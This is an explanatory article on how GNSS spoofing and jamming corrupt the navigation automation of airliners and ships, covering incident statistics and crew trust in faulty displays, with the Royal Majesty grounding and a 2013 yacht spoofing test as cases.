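# What real navigation spoofing incidents reveal about human trust in compromised automation

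## What does a false satellite signal do to the automation on an aircraft or a ship?

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a constellation of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver calculate its position and the time. Four systems cover the globe: GPS (United States), Galileo (European Union), GLONASS (Russia) and BeiDou (China). Airliners and merchant ships routinely navigate by them, and much of the other equipment on board gets its position or time from the same receivers. GNSS spoofing is the broadcast of counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver compute a false position or time.

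Experts had known of the weakness for a decade or more before spoofing began to severely disrupt civil aviation. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the joint work of 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and officials, dates the start of that disruption to September 2023. The workgroup estimated that by August 2024 about 1,500 flights a day were being spoofed. Almost all the signals come from military units in or near conflict zones, which use them to misdirect drones and guided weapons and sometimes to disrupt shipping. The workgroup found no direct attacks on civil aircraft. An airliner over the eastern Mediterranean is usually not the target, but its equipment still takes in the falsified data.

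Spoofing incidents provide rare evidence, outside experiments, of how trained people behave when an adversary manipulates what their automation computes. People who oversee AI systems may face a similar situation. Understanding these incidents requires some knowledge of the systems behind the displays, because a false position reaches a crew through many systems at once, and only some of them make the error visible.

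### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts its location, its status and the precise time from an atomic clock, as the US government's poster *How GPS Works* sets out. The receiver subtracts the time in the signal from the time of arrival and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, according to NIST, the US standards institute, so a signal from directly overhead takes roughly 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

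The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. Because the receiver times all the signals at the same moment, Scientific American explains, the same clock error distorts every distance, and the receiver can solve for it. Write (x, y, z) for the receiver's position, b for its clock error, c for the speed of light and (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) for the known position of satellite i. The measured distance is then

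ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns. The solution gives its position and also very accurate time, which is why so much equipment uses GNSS as a clock.

These equations do not identify the sender, so a receiver will compute a position from any set of signals whose timings fit together, including counterfeit ones. Receivers have a self-check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses the spare equations that a fifth or sixth satellite provides. It leaves out each satellite in turn and looks for a solution that fits markedly better than the rest, which exposes a single faulty satellite. OPSGROUP points out that RAIM's designers never meant it to catch spoofing, and it cannot do so when all the signals are false and consistent with one another.

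The genuine signals are also very faint, reaching the ground at around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. The civil signals follow public standards, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that they are easy to imitate and that most devices accept whatever they receive. Some satellite operators have begun to add authentication, but using it generally takes a new receiver, according to *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners.

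Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position, whereas spoofing gives the receiver a wrong position. In its bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, writes that crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but that spoofing can take longer to detect and so carries more risk. It adds that no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

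Jamming can produce false positions too. In April 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland sailed the vessel *Pole Star* back and forth through a jammed area off Flamborough Head. Grant, Williams and colleagues, in *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation*, describe what two ordinary marine receivers did at the edges of the area, where the noise was about as strong as the satellite signals. Both gave positions that were up to tens of kilometres out and marked them as valid, and the speeds they reported peaked above 5,000 knots. One of those positions was on land, 22 kilometres west of the ship. A more expensive surveying receiver gave no position under the same conditions, which is safer. Many sources count jamming and spoofing together as "interference", partly because their effects on board overlap in this way.

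### One false position in an airliner

A false satellite signal enters the aircraft through its GPS receiver. OPSGROUP reproduces the display of an Airbus A320 in Iraqi airspace on which the GPS line shows a false position, a wrong altitude and a ground speed of zero, while the flight management system still has the right position. At that stage the false data has not yet spread to the navigation solution. But the receiver sends position, velocity and time to many other systems over a shared data connection, and OPSGROUP regards the inability to disconnect the receiver from them as a major problem.

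The flight management system is the computer that holds the route and guides the autopilot along it. It can draw on GPS, on distances and bearings from ground radio beacons, and on the inertial reference system, which tracks position from measured accelerations and rotations and drifts slowly unless corrected. Older systems try these sources in a fixed order, starting with GPS, while newer ones look for the most accurate source.

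Both rules make sense when the signals are honest. A simplified calculation shows how lopsided the result can be. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. If GPS is good to 10 metres and the inertial estimate has drifted to an uncertainty of one nautical mile (1,852 metres), the weight on GPS is

1,852² / (1,852² + 10²) ≈ 0.99997

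and the inertial position hardly counts. Real systems are more elaborate and some reject sudden jumps, but the accuracy figures come largely from the receiver itself, and a spoofed receiver can report high integrity. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, describes the consequence. Some designs adopt the false GNSS position even while the inertial and radio positions remain valid and accurate. The aircraft may then drift or turn off its route, and the moving map may show it in the wrong place.

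On some aircraft, a false GPS position can also prevent radio beacons from serving as a separate check. The flight management system stores the location of every beacon, so it can reject nearby beacons as too far away even though they are transmitting correctly. It also uses the aircraft's supposed position to choose which beacons to tune, and the FAA's manual for pilots warns that this automatic tuning can go wrong. This is shared dependence, in which two apparently separate sources fail together because both rely on the same input. Engineers call the general problem common-mode or common-cause failure, and the sociologist Charles Perrow made it central to the study of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

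The effect of spoofing on an inertial system depends on the system's generation. A traditional unit does not use GPS in flight, so spoofing can corrupt it only if the crew aligns it on the ground with a false GPS position. "Hybrid" units, common since about 2010, use GPS to correct the drift in their inertial position. According to the equipment maker Honeywell Aerospace, the hybrid position in newer systems resists the false signal at first, and the growing gap between it and the GPS position gives the crew some indication of trouble. Eventually the hybrid position becomes false too. Older hybrid units do not detect the jump in GPS position, so their hybrid position shifts immediately. All hybrid units also keep a purely inertial position, which drifts but is unaffected by the spoofing. Crews can deselect the GPS and hybrid inputs to the flight management system, though the procedure varies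 by aircraft type.

Deselecting GPS in the route computer does not protect the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a database of terrain and orders the crew to pull up if the ground ahead is too close. IFALPA notes that the system's forward-looking functions take raw GNSS data directly, so they may still be contaminated after the crew has cleaned up the route computer. GPS altitude matters as much as horizontal position, and a corrupted altitude can set off false alerts long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. The system can also fail to warn of real terrain. An older, basic layer measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which spoofing does not affect, but it gives less warning. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a false order to pull up can also override a real traffic alert.

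Some weather radars receive GPS data through the terrain system and use it to help remove ground echoes from the picture. Crews have reported that some radars failed to show thunderstorm cells after spoofing. OPSGROUP is cautious about blaming spoofing, because radio interference near the transmitters could produce the same symptom.

GPS continually resets the aircraft clock, so a false signal can also change the time and date. Crews have seen the clock jump to dates in the past or well into the future. Datalink, the text messaging between pilots and controllers, uses that clock to timestamp messages. On one of the two main networks, the ground system can reject messages as too old or dated in the future, and the aircraft can mark incoming messages invalid without notifying the crew. The other network does not compare the times. It may mark a message as late, but the crew can still use it.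 EASA says a wrong time or date can also disrupt fuel computation.

Finally, the aircraft sends the false position to others through ADS-B, the broadcast in which it reports its own location. ADS-B relies entirely on GPS, even if the inertial system has a better position. Controllers with radar can see that the broadcast position differs from the radar position, but controllers and pilots who have only the broadcast see the aircraft in the wrong place.

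The list of affected systems is still growing. In 2024, OPSGROUP treated the instrument landing system, a radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway, as an alternative that remained available. It also found that the collision avoidance system worked normally for traffic within about 40 nautical miles. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) now lists both among the systems that interference can degrade. The bulletin doesn't explain how interference affects the landing system and gives no count of cases, so it is weak evidence that landing aids are failing in any numbers. It better supports the federation's main worry, that nobody knows everywhere GNSS data goes inside a modern aircraft.

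### Why equipment can stay wrong after the signal stops

A receiver needs each satellite's position, so it downloads orbital data from the satellites and stores the data with a time stamp. Spoofing can leave false data in the receiver's memory. OPSGROUP describes a worst case in which the false data are for satellites that are below the horizon at the time, and the time stamp is set in the future.

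After the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the receiver locks on to the real satellites overhead, and position and time both look right. An hour or more later, some other satellites rise. The receiver compares time stamps and keeps the false orbit data it has stored, because they appear newer than the genuine data now arriving. It then combines real signals with wrong orbits. The self-check can cope with one bad satellite and perhaps a few, but the position gets steadily worse as the good satellites set. Restarting may not help, because most receivers restart "warm", which preserves the stored orbits. Only a full reset clears them, and OPSGROUP knows of receivers that had to go back to the manufacturer.

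It is unclear how often this exact sequence occurs. OPSGROUP offers it as a plausible explanation for one flight, United 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The flight encountered spoofing early on, and its reported track was jagged for the rest of the way. An inertial system coasting alone would have drifted smoothly, so the jagged track is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. There is broader evidence for slow recovery in general. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, draws on a sample of about 370,000 flights and finds that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

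IFALPA warns that the effects of a false signal may appear on the aircraft's next flight, and its 2026 bulletin recommends a reset on the ground after every flight that interference may have affected. Without one, a new crew that has not been near a conflict zone could face problems caused on the previous flight.

### The same error on a ship

A ship has fewer layers between the satellite receiver and the steering than an aircraft does, and fewer alternatives to satellite navigation. Shaw (2025) writes in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* that aircraft have radio beacons and high-grade inertial systems, while ships have limited backups and depend mainly on the alertness of the people on the bridge for resilience.

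The receiver feeds ECDIS, the electronic chart display, which shows the ship's position and has largely replaced paper charts. Ships commonly carry a second ECDIS as a backup, which protects against a broken screen or a crashed computer. But INTERTANKO warns that the same false position and speed can reach both units, so the two displays may agree only because they depend on the same bad input.

The error can pass from the chart to the autopilot. Suppose the autopilot is holding a planned track and the reported position slides 200 metres to the left while the ship is still on the track. The autopilot steers right until the reported position is back on the track. The chart then shows no error, but the ship is 200 metres to the right of where it should be.

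In trials with vessels of Trinity House, the English lighthouse authority, jamming too weak to block GPS altogether had a similar effect. It produced a slowly growing position error that nobody detected until the autopilot had changed the ship's course in response. Shaw reports that no alarm sounded on the bridge. At higher power the receiver lost GPS completely and the alarms did go off, which made the stronger interference easier to deal with in that respect.

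AIS broadcasts a ship's position much as ADS-B broadcasts an aircraft's, so any error in that position reaches everyone nearby. During the Flamborough Head trial, the *Pole Star*'s radar showed a nearby vessel some distance south of the position that vessel was broadcasting over AIS. Grant and colleagues worried that an officer would have to decide which of the two positions to believe.

Radar is the bridge team's best way to catch the error, because its echoes come from real coastlines and ships. When the officer overlays the radar image on the electronic chart, the software positions the radar image using the ship's reported position. If that position is false, the echo of the coast no longer lines up with the charted coast. INTERTANKO ranks this overlay among the best ways to detect a false position, but it works only within radar range of a recognisable shore.

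Even the radar display is connected to GNSS. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* gives results from a UK Royal Institute of Navigation survey of 271 people, most of them captains or deck officers. The table shows how many reported an effect on each system.

| System on the ship | Respondents reporting an effect |
|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | 85% |
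| AIS | 75% |
| ECDIS | 70% |
| Radar | 51% |
| Satellite communications | 33% |
| Voice radios (VHF, MF, HF) | 29% |
| NAVTEX (text safety warnings) | 15% |

These are recollections from people who chose to answer, and the questions covered interference as a whole, so the figures do not show how often a system displayed false data rather than raising an alarm or going blank. They do show how widely the effects spread through a ship's equipment. In its announcement, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), the institute criticises unnecessary connections between GNSS and radar, radios, clocks and speed logs, many of which do not need satellite data for their main job. Officers are normally advised to compare GNSS speed with log speed, but that check is much less useful on a ship where the log itself takes GNSS data.

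Safety4Sea (2026) reports the institute's warning that spoofing may also prevent emergency beacons and man-overboard buttons from working as designed, which could delay a rescue. In 20% of cases, a ship's receiver needed manual adjustment or a power cycle before it worked properly again. No respondent reported having to replace one.

### Compromised automation and ordinary failure

In all these cases the automation is compromised in the sense that it works as designed on inputs that an adversary has falsified. The receiver solves its equations correctly, and the autopilot steers accurately towards the planned track. The adversary is usually not targeting that particular ship or aircraft.

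Most training and equipment design is meant for ordinary failures, in which a part breaks, its output stops or strays out of range, a self-test detects the problem, and a fault light sends the crew to a checklist. A second unit normally still works, because separate parts seldom break at once. If each of two receivers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given voyage, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Spoofing removes that independence because both receivers take in the same counterfeit signals and compute the same false position, so a monitor that compares them detects no disagreement.

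IATA notes that false positions sometimes reach the cockpit without any warning. Alarms do sound in many encounters, but they tend to indicate a consequence, such as a lost datalink or a radar that has lost stabilisation, and the crew must work out the cause. Disagreements between instruments are more useful clues. EASA (2026) lists abnormal gaps between ground speed and airspeed, shifts in time, and discrepancies between navigation positions. The distinction between a deceived receiver and a faulty one is less clear when the receiver has stored false orbits, because its data can remain wrong after the encounter even though no part has broken.

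### Reliance on automation that may be compromised

The human factors paper *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) calls trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It adds that good trust is specific to a particular function and time. Time matters especially in satellite navigation, because a receiver that works very well one day may be dangerous the next, in another stretch of sea. INTERTANKO's advice for the end of an encounter with interference is an example of calibrated trust. The officer confirms the restored position by radar or manual fixes before selecting GNSS again, and then keeps watching it.

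Lee and See describe overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can deliver. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had earlier called the resulting overreliance "misuse" in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Infomarine's *Lessons learned* relays a case from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, in which the crew of a passenger ferry relied solely on an ECDIS display that was wrong. They did not realise that the ship had touched ground twice until someone told them. The case illustrates overtrust, whatever caused the display error.

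Automation bias concerns a single judgement more than a general attitude. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who developed the idea in the 1990s, described people using an automated cue as a substitute for looking and thinking for themselves. Someone may miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, or follow an automated output against other evidence. Shaw writes that mariners still find the precise position on ECDIS compelling even when they suspect GNSS errors. This is a specialist's observation, not a measurement, but overtrust alone does not account for an officer who has doubts and follows the display anyway.

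Parasuraman and Riley use the term "disuse" for neglecting or switching off automation that would help, and they saw frequent false alarms as a common reason for it. IFALPA fears that false terrain warnings will have this effect, because a pilot who has had one may disregard a similar warning that is real. Whether ignoring a warning is disuse or well-calibrated trust depends on the state of the terrain system at that moment, which the crew often cannot see directly after spoofing.

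## How common is interference, and what can the counts show?

How much a crew should trust a position or a terrain warning depends partly on how often the signals behind it are false, and nobody counts that directly. The published figures come from crew reports, data that aircraft record in flight, and analysis of the positions that aircraft and ships broadcast. These methods detect different events, but secondary accounts often quote the results as if they measured the same thing.

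### Where the aviation figures come from

In September 2023 OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots, dispatchers and controllers, received about 20 reports of similar symptoms from aircraft in the area around Baghdad. By November it had 50. The following summer it convened a spoofing workgroup, which, according to OPSGROUP (2024), did its work in six weeks. Universities and several military bodies also contributed. The group had broad expertise, but its participants were volunteers, many of whom presumably joined because they were already worried about spoofing, and it produced an industry assessment without official standing. The same caution applies to the workgroup's survey of almost 2,000 flight crew, about 70% of whom rated their concern as very high or extreme.

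Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services estimated the report's traffic figures by running algorithms over ADS-B broadcasts, so the figures do not depend on the volunteers' impressions. They estimated that spoofed flights rose from 300 a day early in 2024 to 1,500 a day in August, with a total of 41,000 between 15 July and 15 August. That total averages about 1,280 a day over the 32 days, so the 1,500 figure probably describes the later part of the summer.

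The starting figure is less certain. OPSGROUP gives 300 flights a day as the level for both January and the first half of the year, and dates the clear rise to April. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Electronic Warfare* (2024) cites press figures from the same Swiss data, which rise from a few dozen flights a day in February to more than 1,100 in August. An average of 300 over the half-year fits both accounts better than a January level of 300.

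Another widely quoted number is the 36,253 interference events that IATA, the airline association, counted from January 2023 to September 2024. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) says these were incidents reported to an IATA exchange, 25,756 of them jamming and 10,497 spoofing, or 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights in total. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) credits both this count and the OPSGROUP report to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Jehad Faqir, a regional safety head at IATA, presented the count at an ICAO meeting in Doha in May 2025, which probably explains why it was credited to ICAO.

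IATA also runs a separate programme that uses data recorded by aircraft, so it does not depend on anyone deciding to report. IATA's 2026 risk assessment gives 39.9 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. One flight can lose the signal several times, so fewer than 57 flights per 1,000 may have been affected in 2025. The programme has no separate measure of spoofing yet, though IATA is developing one. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, cites data from the same programme showing a 220% rise in signal losses between 2021 and 2024. The rate per 1,000 flights only doubled over those years, from 28.1 to 56.1, so the rest of the rise presumably reflects a larger number of recorded flights.

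The hardest figure to trace is EASA's count of about 6,000 spoofing events in a year, a quarter of them on approach to landing. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* takes it from Simon Innocent, a manager at Honeywell, which sells equipment designed to resist spoofing. Innocent cited no EASA document. He dated the events to 2024, but RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of the same article, dates them to 2025. The total is plausible, since IATA's 10,497 spoofing reports over 21 months also work out at about 6,000 a year. The share on approach has no such support. It matters more than the total because it would mean about 1,500 events a year among aircraft flying low in dense traffic.

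| Figure | Who counted | What they counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 300 flights a day rising to 1,500, during 2024 | Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI, for OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights, estimated from ADS-B |
| 41,000 flights, 15 July to 15 August 2024 | The same | The same |
| 36,253 events, January 2023 to September 2024 | IATA, presented by Faqir | Jamming and spoofing incidents, from reports |
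| 39.9, 56.1 and 57.1 per 1,000 flights in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | IATA | Signal losses, from data recorded on the aircraft |
| About 6,000 events in 2024 or 2025 | EASA, according to a Honeywell manager in Aviation Week | Spoofing events, basis not given |

Even specialist sources misreport these numbers. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the association of air traffic control providers, cites OPSGROUP for a rise from 300 to more than 3,000 incidents a day of "spoofing and jamming". OPSGROUP's figure was 1,500, and it covered only spoofing. Aviation Week's *GPS Needs To Toughen Up, Or Get Trampled Down* (2025) gives the period for the 41,000 flights as 15 August to 15 September, which is a month too late.

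### How tracking finds an affected flight

An ADS-B message carries the aircraft's position and a code for how far off that position might be. Aireon, which collects these broadcasts by satellite, uses them in *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) to infer the condition of an aircraft's navigation system. Under jamming, the code falls to a low value or the position reports stop. When many aircraft in the same area show this at the same time, an onboard fault is unlikely to be the cause.

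Spoofing leaves a different trace, because the aircraft keeps reporting positions but they jump. EASA calculates the speed an aircraft would have needed to get from one reported position to the next, and flags any that is physically impossible. For example, an airliner over Larnaca in Cyprus that reported itself ten seconds later at Beirut airport, about 200 kilometres away, would have had to travel at 20 kilometres a second. In the summer of 2024 most spoofed aircraft around Cyprus appeared to be at Beirut, and an algorithm can easily detect many airliners at one impossible location. EASA averages its daily results over 7 and 30 days and checks them against reported occurrences.

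This method does not require the crew to notice or do anything, but it can miss some spoofing. A false position that drifts gradually away from the true one produces no impossible speed, and the method only covers aircraft within range of a receiving station. OPSGROUP warns that the true number of spoofed flights could be significantly higher than its estimate.

Jamming often comes before spoofing and hides where the aircraft was when the false signal took over. For that reason, the Swiss analysts could assign only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights to a region, and OPSGROUP's ranking of the worst-affected airspace uses fewer than half the cases. The opposite problem occurs when receivers stay wrong after the encounter and keep broadcasting bad positions in airspace where nobody is transmitting a false signal. Aireon notes that some aircraft carry receivers robust enough to show no symptoms, so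 tracking misses them even though the signal reached them.

### Are real events 50 times as frequent as reported ones?

A report exists only if someone on board notices a problem, attributes it to interference and takes the trouble to file one, and the airline passes it on. CANSO lists reduced reporting as one effect of the extra workload that interference creates for pilots. Crews may also see little point in reporting interference again on a route where it happens every day.

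Reporting habits vary widely. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, received 7,370 notifications from Finnish operators about interference outside Finland in 2023 (Traficom, 2024), equal to a fifth of IATA's worldwide total for 21 months. Finnish airlines probably report much more of the interference they meet than other airlines do, since flying near several of the affected areas is unlikely to explain so large a share. Inside Finland, notifications rose from 65 in 2022 to 239 in 2023 and about 1,200 in the first four months of 2024, and some of that growth may come from crews learning to report.

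The claim that actual spoofing is 50 times as frequent as reported spoofing also comes from Innocent, who gave no method for it. IATA's two datasets allow a rough test. For the period in which the incident exchange collected 36,253 reports, Faqir gives 998,073 recorded signal losses, which is 28 times as many. But the recorded losses come from about 12.5 million flights and the reports from about 47 million, so rates make a fairer comparison:

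79.85 losses per 1,000 flights / 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights ≈ 104

IATA's 2026 series has much lower loss rates for the same years, presumably because the definition or the set of flights changed. Using 39.9 or 56.1 in place of 79.85 gives a multiple of 52 or 73. All these multiples probably overstate under-reporting, because a crew that loses the signal four times on one flight is likely to file a single report. They are also based on signal loss, which is mostly a sign of jamming.

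The 10,497 reports of spoofing alone average 500 a month. In the peak month of 2024, spoofing affected 41,000 flights, about 82 times that average. This ratio also overstates the gap between flights and reports, since reports in that month must have been well above the average for the period.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has made the most direct comparison of pilot reports with detected events. In *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats*, its head of navigation, Berz (2026), puts the monthly number of reports at between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected events from December 2025 to May 2026. That is between 12 and 38 detected events for every report.

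So a multiple in the tens looks right, and 50 is within the range of these estimates, though above the most direct one. Nobody has measured the multiple for spoofing specifically, and it changes with the month, the airline and the definition of an event, so it is not a reliable conversion factor.

### Has spoofing peaked?

Researchers at Stanford University who track interference through ADS-B found that spoofing affected a smaller share of all flight minutes in 2025 than in 2024. They suggest that less spoofing in Israel may explain the fall. Over the same period, the number of spoofing events rose and spoofing spread to more places, including Myanmar (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*).

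The two trends are compatible because flight minutes give most weight to busy airspace. If a transmitter near the crowded routes of the eastern Mediterranean stops operating, the total falls by many minutes. A new transmitter in Myanmar adds events and a new location, but few minutes. The risk may therefore have grown for an airline that never flew near Israel, even as the world average fell.

IATA's incident reports are weak evidence of the same trend. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) reports that spoofing incidents were 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and jamming incidents 67% higher. Faqir had put the rise in spoofing reports at 375% within the period to September 2024, which would imply that spoofing peaked in 2024 and then partly declined. However, the comparison periods differ, and spoofing rose sharply only in the last months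 of 2023, which raises the base for the full-year comparison. The aviation record supports a steep rise in interference to the summer of 2024, followed by a plateau in signal losses and spoofing that was more widespread but less concentrated.

The false positions have also changed. Spoofers used to make aircraft appear to be at a fixed point, often an airport, probably to trigger the built-in rules that force consumer drones to land near airports. Romano and colleagues now find false positions that move, most commonly in circles, in many regions.

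### Counting affected ships

Analysts count affected ships in much the same way, using AIS positions that place a vessel on land or show it moving in circles. The largest current figures come from *Top 9 Maritime Risks From Q2 2026* (2026), by the maritime intelligence company Windward. It counts 171,286 distinct vessels that experienced GPS jamming at least once between April and June 2026, down 35% from a peak of 262,117 in the last quarter of 2025. The daily count peaked at 13,090 on 7 March 2026, a week after the war in Iran began.

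The world's merchant fleet has only a little over 100,000 ships, so these totals must include many fishing boats, tugs and other small craft, or count some vessels more than once. Windward's earlier reports gave much lower figures, about 13,000 affected vessels for the second quarter of 2025 and 11,600 for the third. Its first report on the final quarter of 2025 described a fall in every area except one Russian port, yet that quarter is now the peak of its series. The company has evidently changed what it counts, so the old and new figures cannot be treated as one trend.

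Windward's "jamming" also includes ships that appeared at airports and at a nuclear power plant. Its numbers are better read as interference in general.

Another weakness of AIS tracking is that some crews falsify their own broadcasts, which is less of a problem with airliners. Shipping Telegraph reports that vessels carrying sanctioned oil do this to hide port calls and transfers at sea. When a ship appears in the wrong place on the map, it may have been spoofed, or its crew may have falsified its position.

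Counts from aircraft cannot fill the gap, because an airliner at cruising height has a line of sight to a transmitter 400 kilometres away, whereas the horizon shields a ship from transmitters more than a few tens of kilometres away. *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea*, published by the monitoring equipment maker GPSPATRON, describes a ground-level sensor at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland. The sensor detected 84 hours of interference in six months, about 2% of the time, and most of it was jamming.

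### The Royal Institute of Navigation survey

Of the 271 people who answered the institute's survey, 212 had experienced interference, which the published results give as 79%. GPS World reported that the survey was "aimed at anyone in the maritime sector who has experienced GNSS interference", so this figure does not estimate how common the experience is among mariners. The quoted margin of error, 6 percentage points either way, would apply to a random sample, which this was not. 61% of the responses came from tankers.

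The survey is more useful for showing what an encounter is like. Over 80% of respondents who had been in the Persian Gulf had met interference with GNSS or AIS, and more than half of encounters there affected the ship for many hours or longer than a day. In the Baltic, roughly a third of respondents reported daily interference and a third reported none, probably because interference is much worse in the east than in the west. Officers who have sailed in the Baltic may therefore have had quite different chances to learn what a false position looks like.

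### Why no detection rate follows

Since tracking gives the number of affected flights and the databases give the number of reports, it is tempting to divide one by the other and call the result the share of crews who noticed. Write d for the share of affected crews who notice something wrong and s for the share of those who then report it. If every report matches a detected event, the comparison yields only the product:

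reports / detected events = d × s

Berz's highest monthly figure, 8.1%, could mean that every crew noticed the false position and about one in twelve reported it, or that about one in twelve noticed and all of those reported it. So d could be anything from 8.1% to 100%. The database leaves out crews that missed the false position as well as crews that spotted it at once but never filed a report.

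A report also doesn't prove that the crew diagnosed the problem correctly at the time, since they may notice a failed clock or a lost datalink and learn the cause only after landing. The Royal Institute of Navigation survey comes closer to the question: 27% of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect spoofing. But this figure measures confidence in the equipment, and respondents can report only the incidents they know about.

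## Do crews notice a false position in real operations?

Crews usually notice when their displayed position jumps, because some equipment on board soon behaves absurdly. If the position drifts slowly, they may not suspect anything for hours. At half a knot, a sideways drift is only about 15 metres a minute, less than the length of most merchant ships.

No database shows how often crews notice a false position, so the evidence comes from individual cases, and it is uneven. It consists mainly of one full accident investigation, one experiment at sea, a set of post-flight reports by pilots, and two ship accidents in which the role of interference is disputed.

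### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The best-documented case of a crew losing its position without noticing involved no attack. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS antenna cable separated about an hour into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed through the water, and ignores wind and current.

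Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest, at an average of half a knot. It ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though its own timings give about 33 and a half.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second in total and then displaying "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, and they took coordinates from that screen every hour to plot the ship's position. Yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters before the grounding, though the crew noticed them immediately afterwards.

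A separate alarm should have caught the fault. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions matched almost exactly and the alarm did not sound. The alarm had sounded during earlier GPS trouble, and the NTSB thinks the officers had come to rely on it instead of checking the receiver.

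The hourly plotting could not reveal the error either, because the plotted coordinates came from the GPS. Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

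In the last hours there was plenty of evidence outside the bridge as well:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye.
- From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red ones were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see.
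- The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing.

At about 22:20 the ship veered and heeled over, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. He had the GPS compared with the Loran-C only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS was wrong. A depth alarm could have warned the crew up to 40 minutes earlier, but someone had left it at zero, the setting used in port.

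The crew was still paying attention, as the master had visited the bridge repeatedly and asked about the buoys. But the officers accepted only evidence that fitted the map display and explained away or ignored the rest. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training and the design of the bridge equipment.

Manufacturers have since made the loss of satellite signals more obvious, and ships now carry a second receiver as standard, so a disconnected antenna should be easier to notice today. However, Baird Maritime's *Probe reveals GPS failure nearly caused ship grounding in Great Barrier Reef* describes a near miss in 2022, when other tasks distracted the second mate from monitoring the ship's passage. Neither improvement helps against spoofing, because both receivers still have a signal and show the same false position.

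### The yacht test of 2013

In June 2013 a team from the University of Texas showed that an attacker could produce this kind of drift on purpose. The researchers were invited aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, and the captain and crew knew about the test. The interference is certain because the researchers caused it, but the test provides little evidence of whether an unsuspecting crew would have noticed the drift.

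In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe a spoofing device that received the genuine signals through an antenna on a yacht's aft deck and sent counterfeit ones towards the ship's antennas above the bridge. At first the false position matched the true one. The device then moved the false position sideways at 0.5 metres per second, about one knot, as if a current were carrying the yacht off its track. The captain steered to bring the displayed position back, and each correction took the yacht further from its intended route. Once the deviation reached 200 metres, the team raised the speed of the false drift to 2 metres per second, and at 700 metres they stopped increasing the offset. The yacht then ran parallel to its intended route while the display showed it inside the planned corridor.

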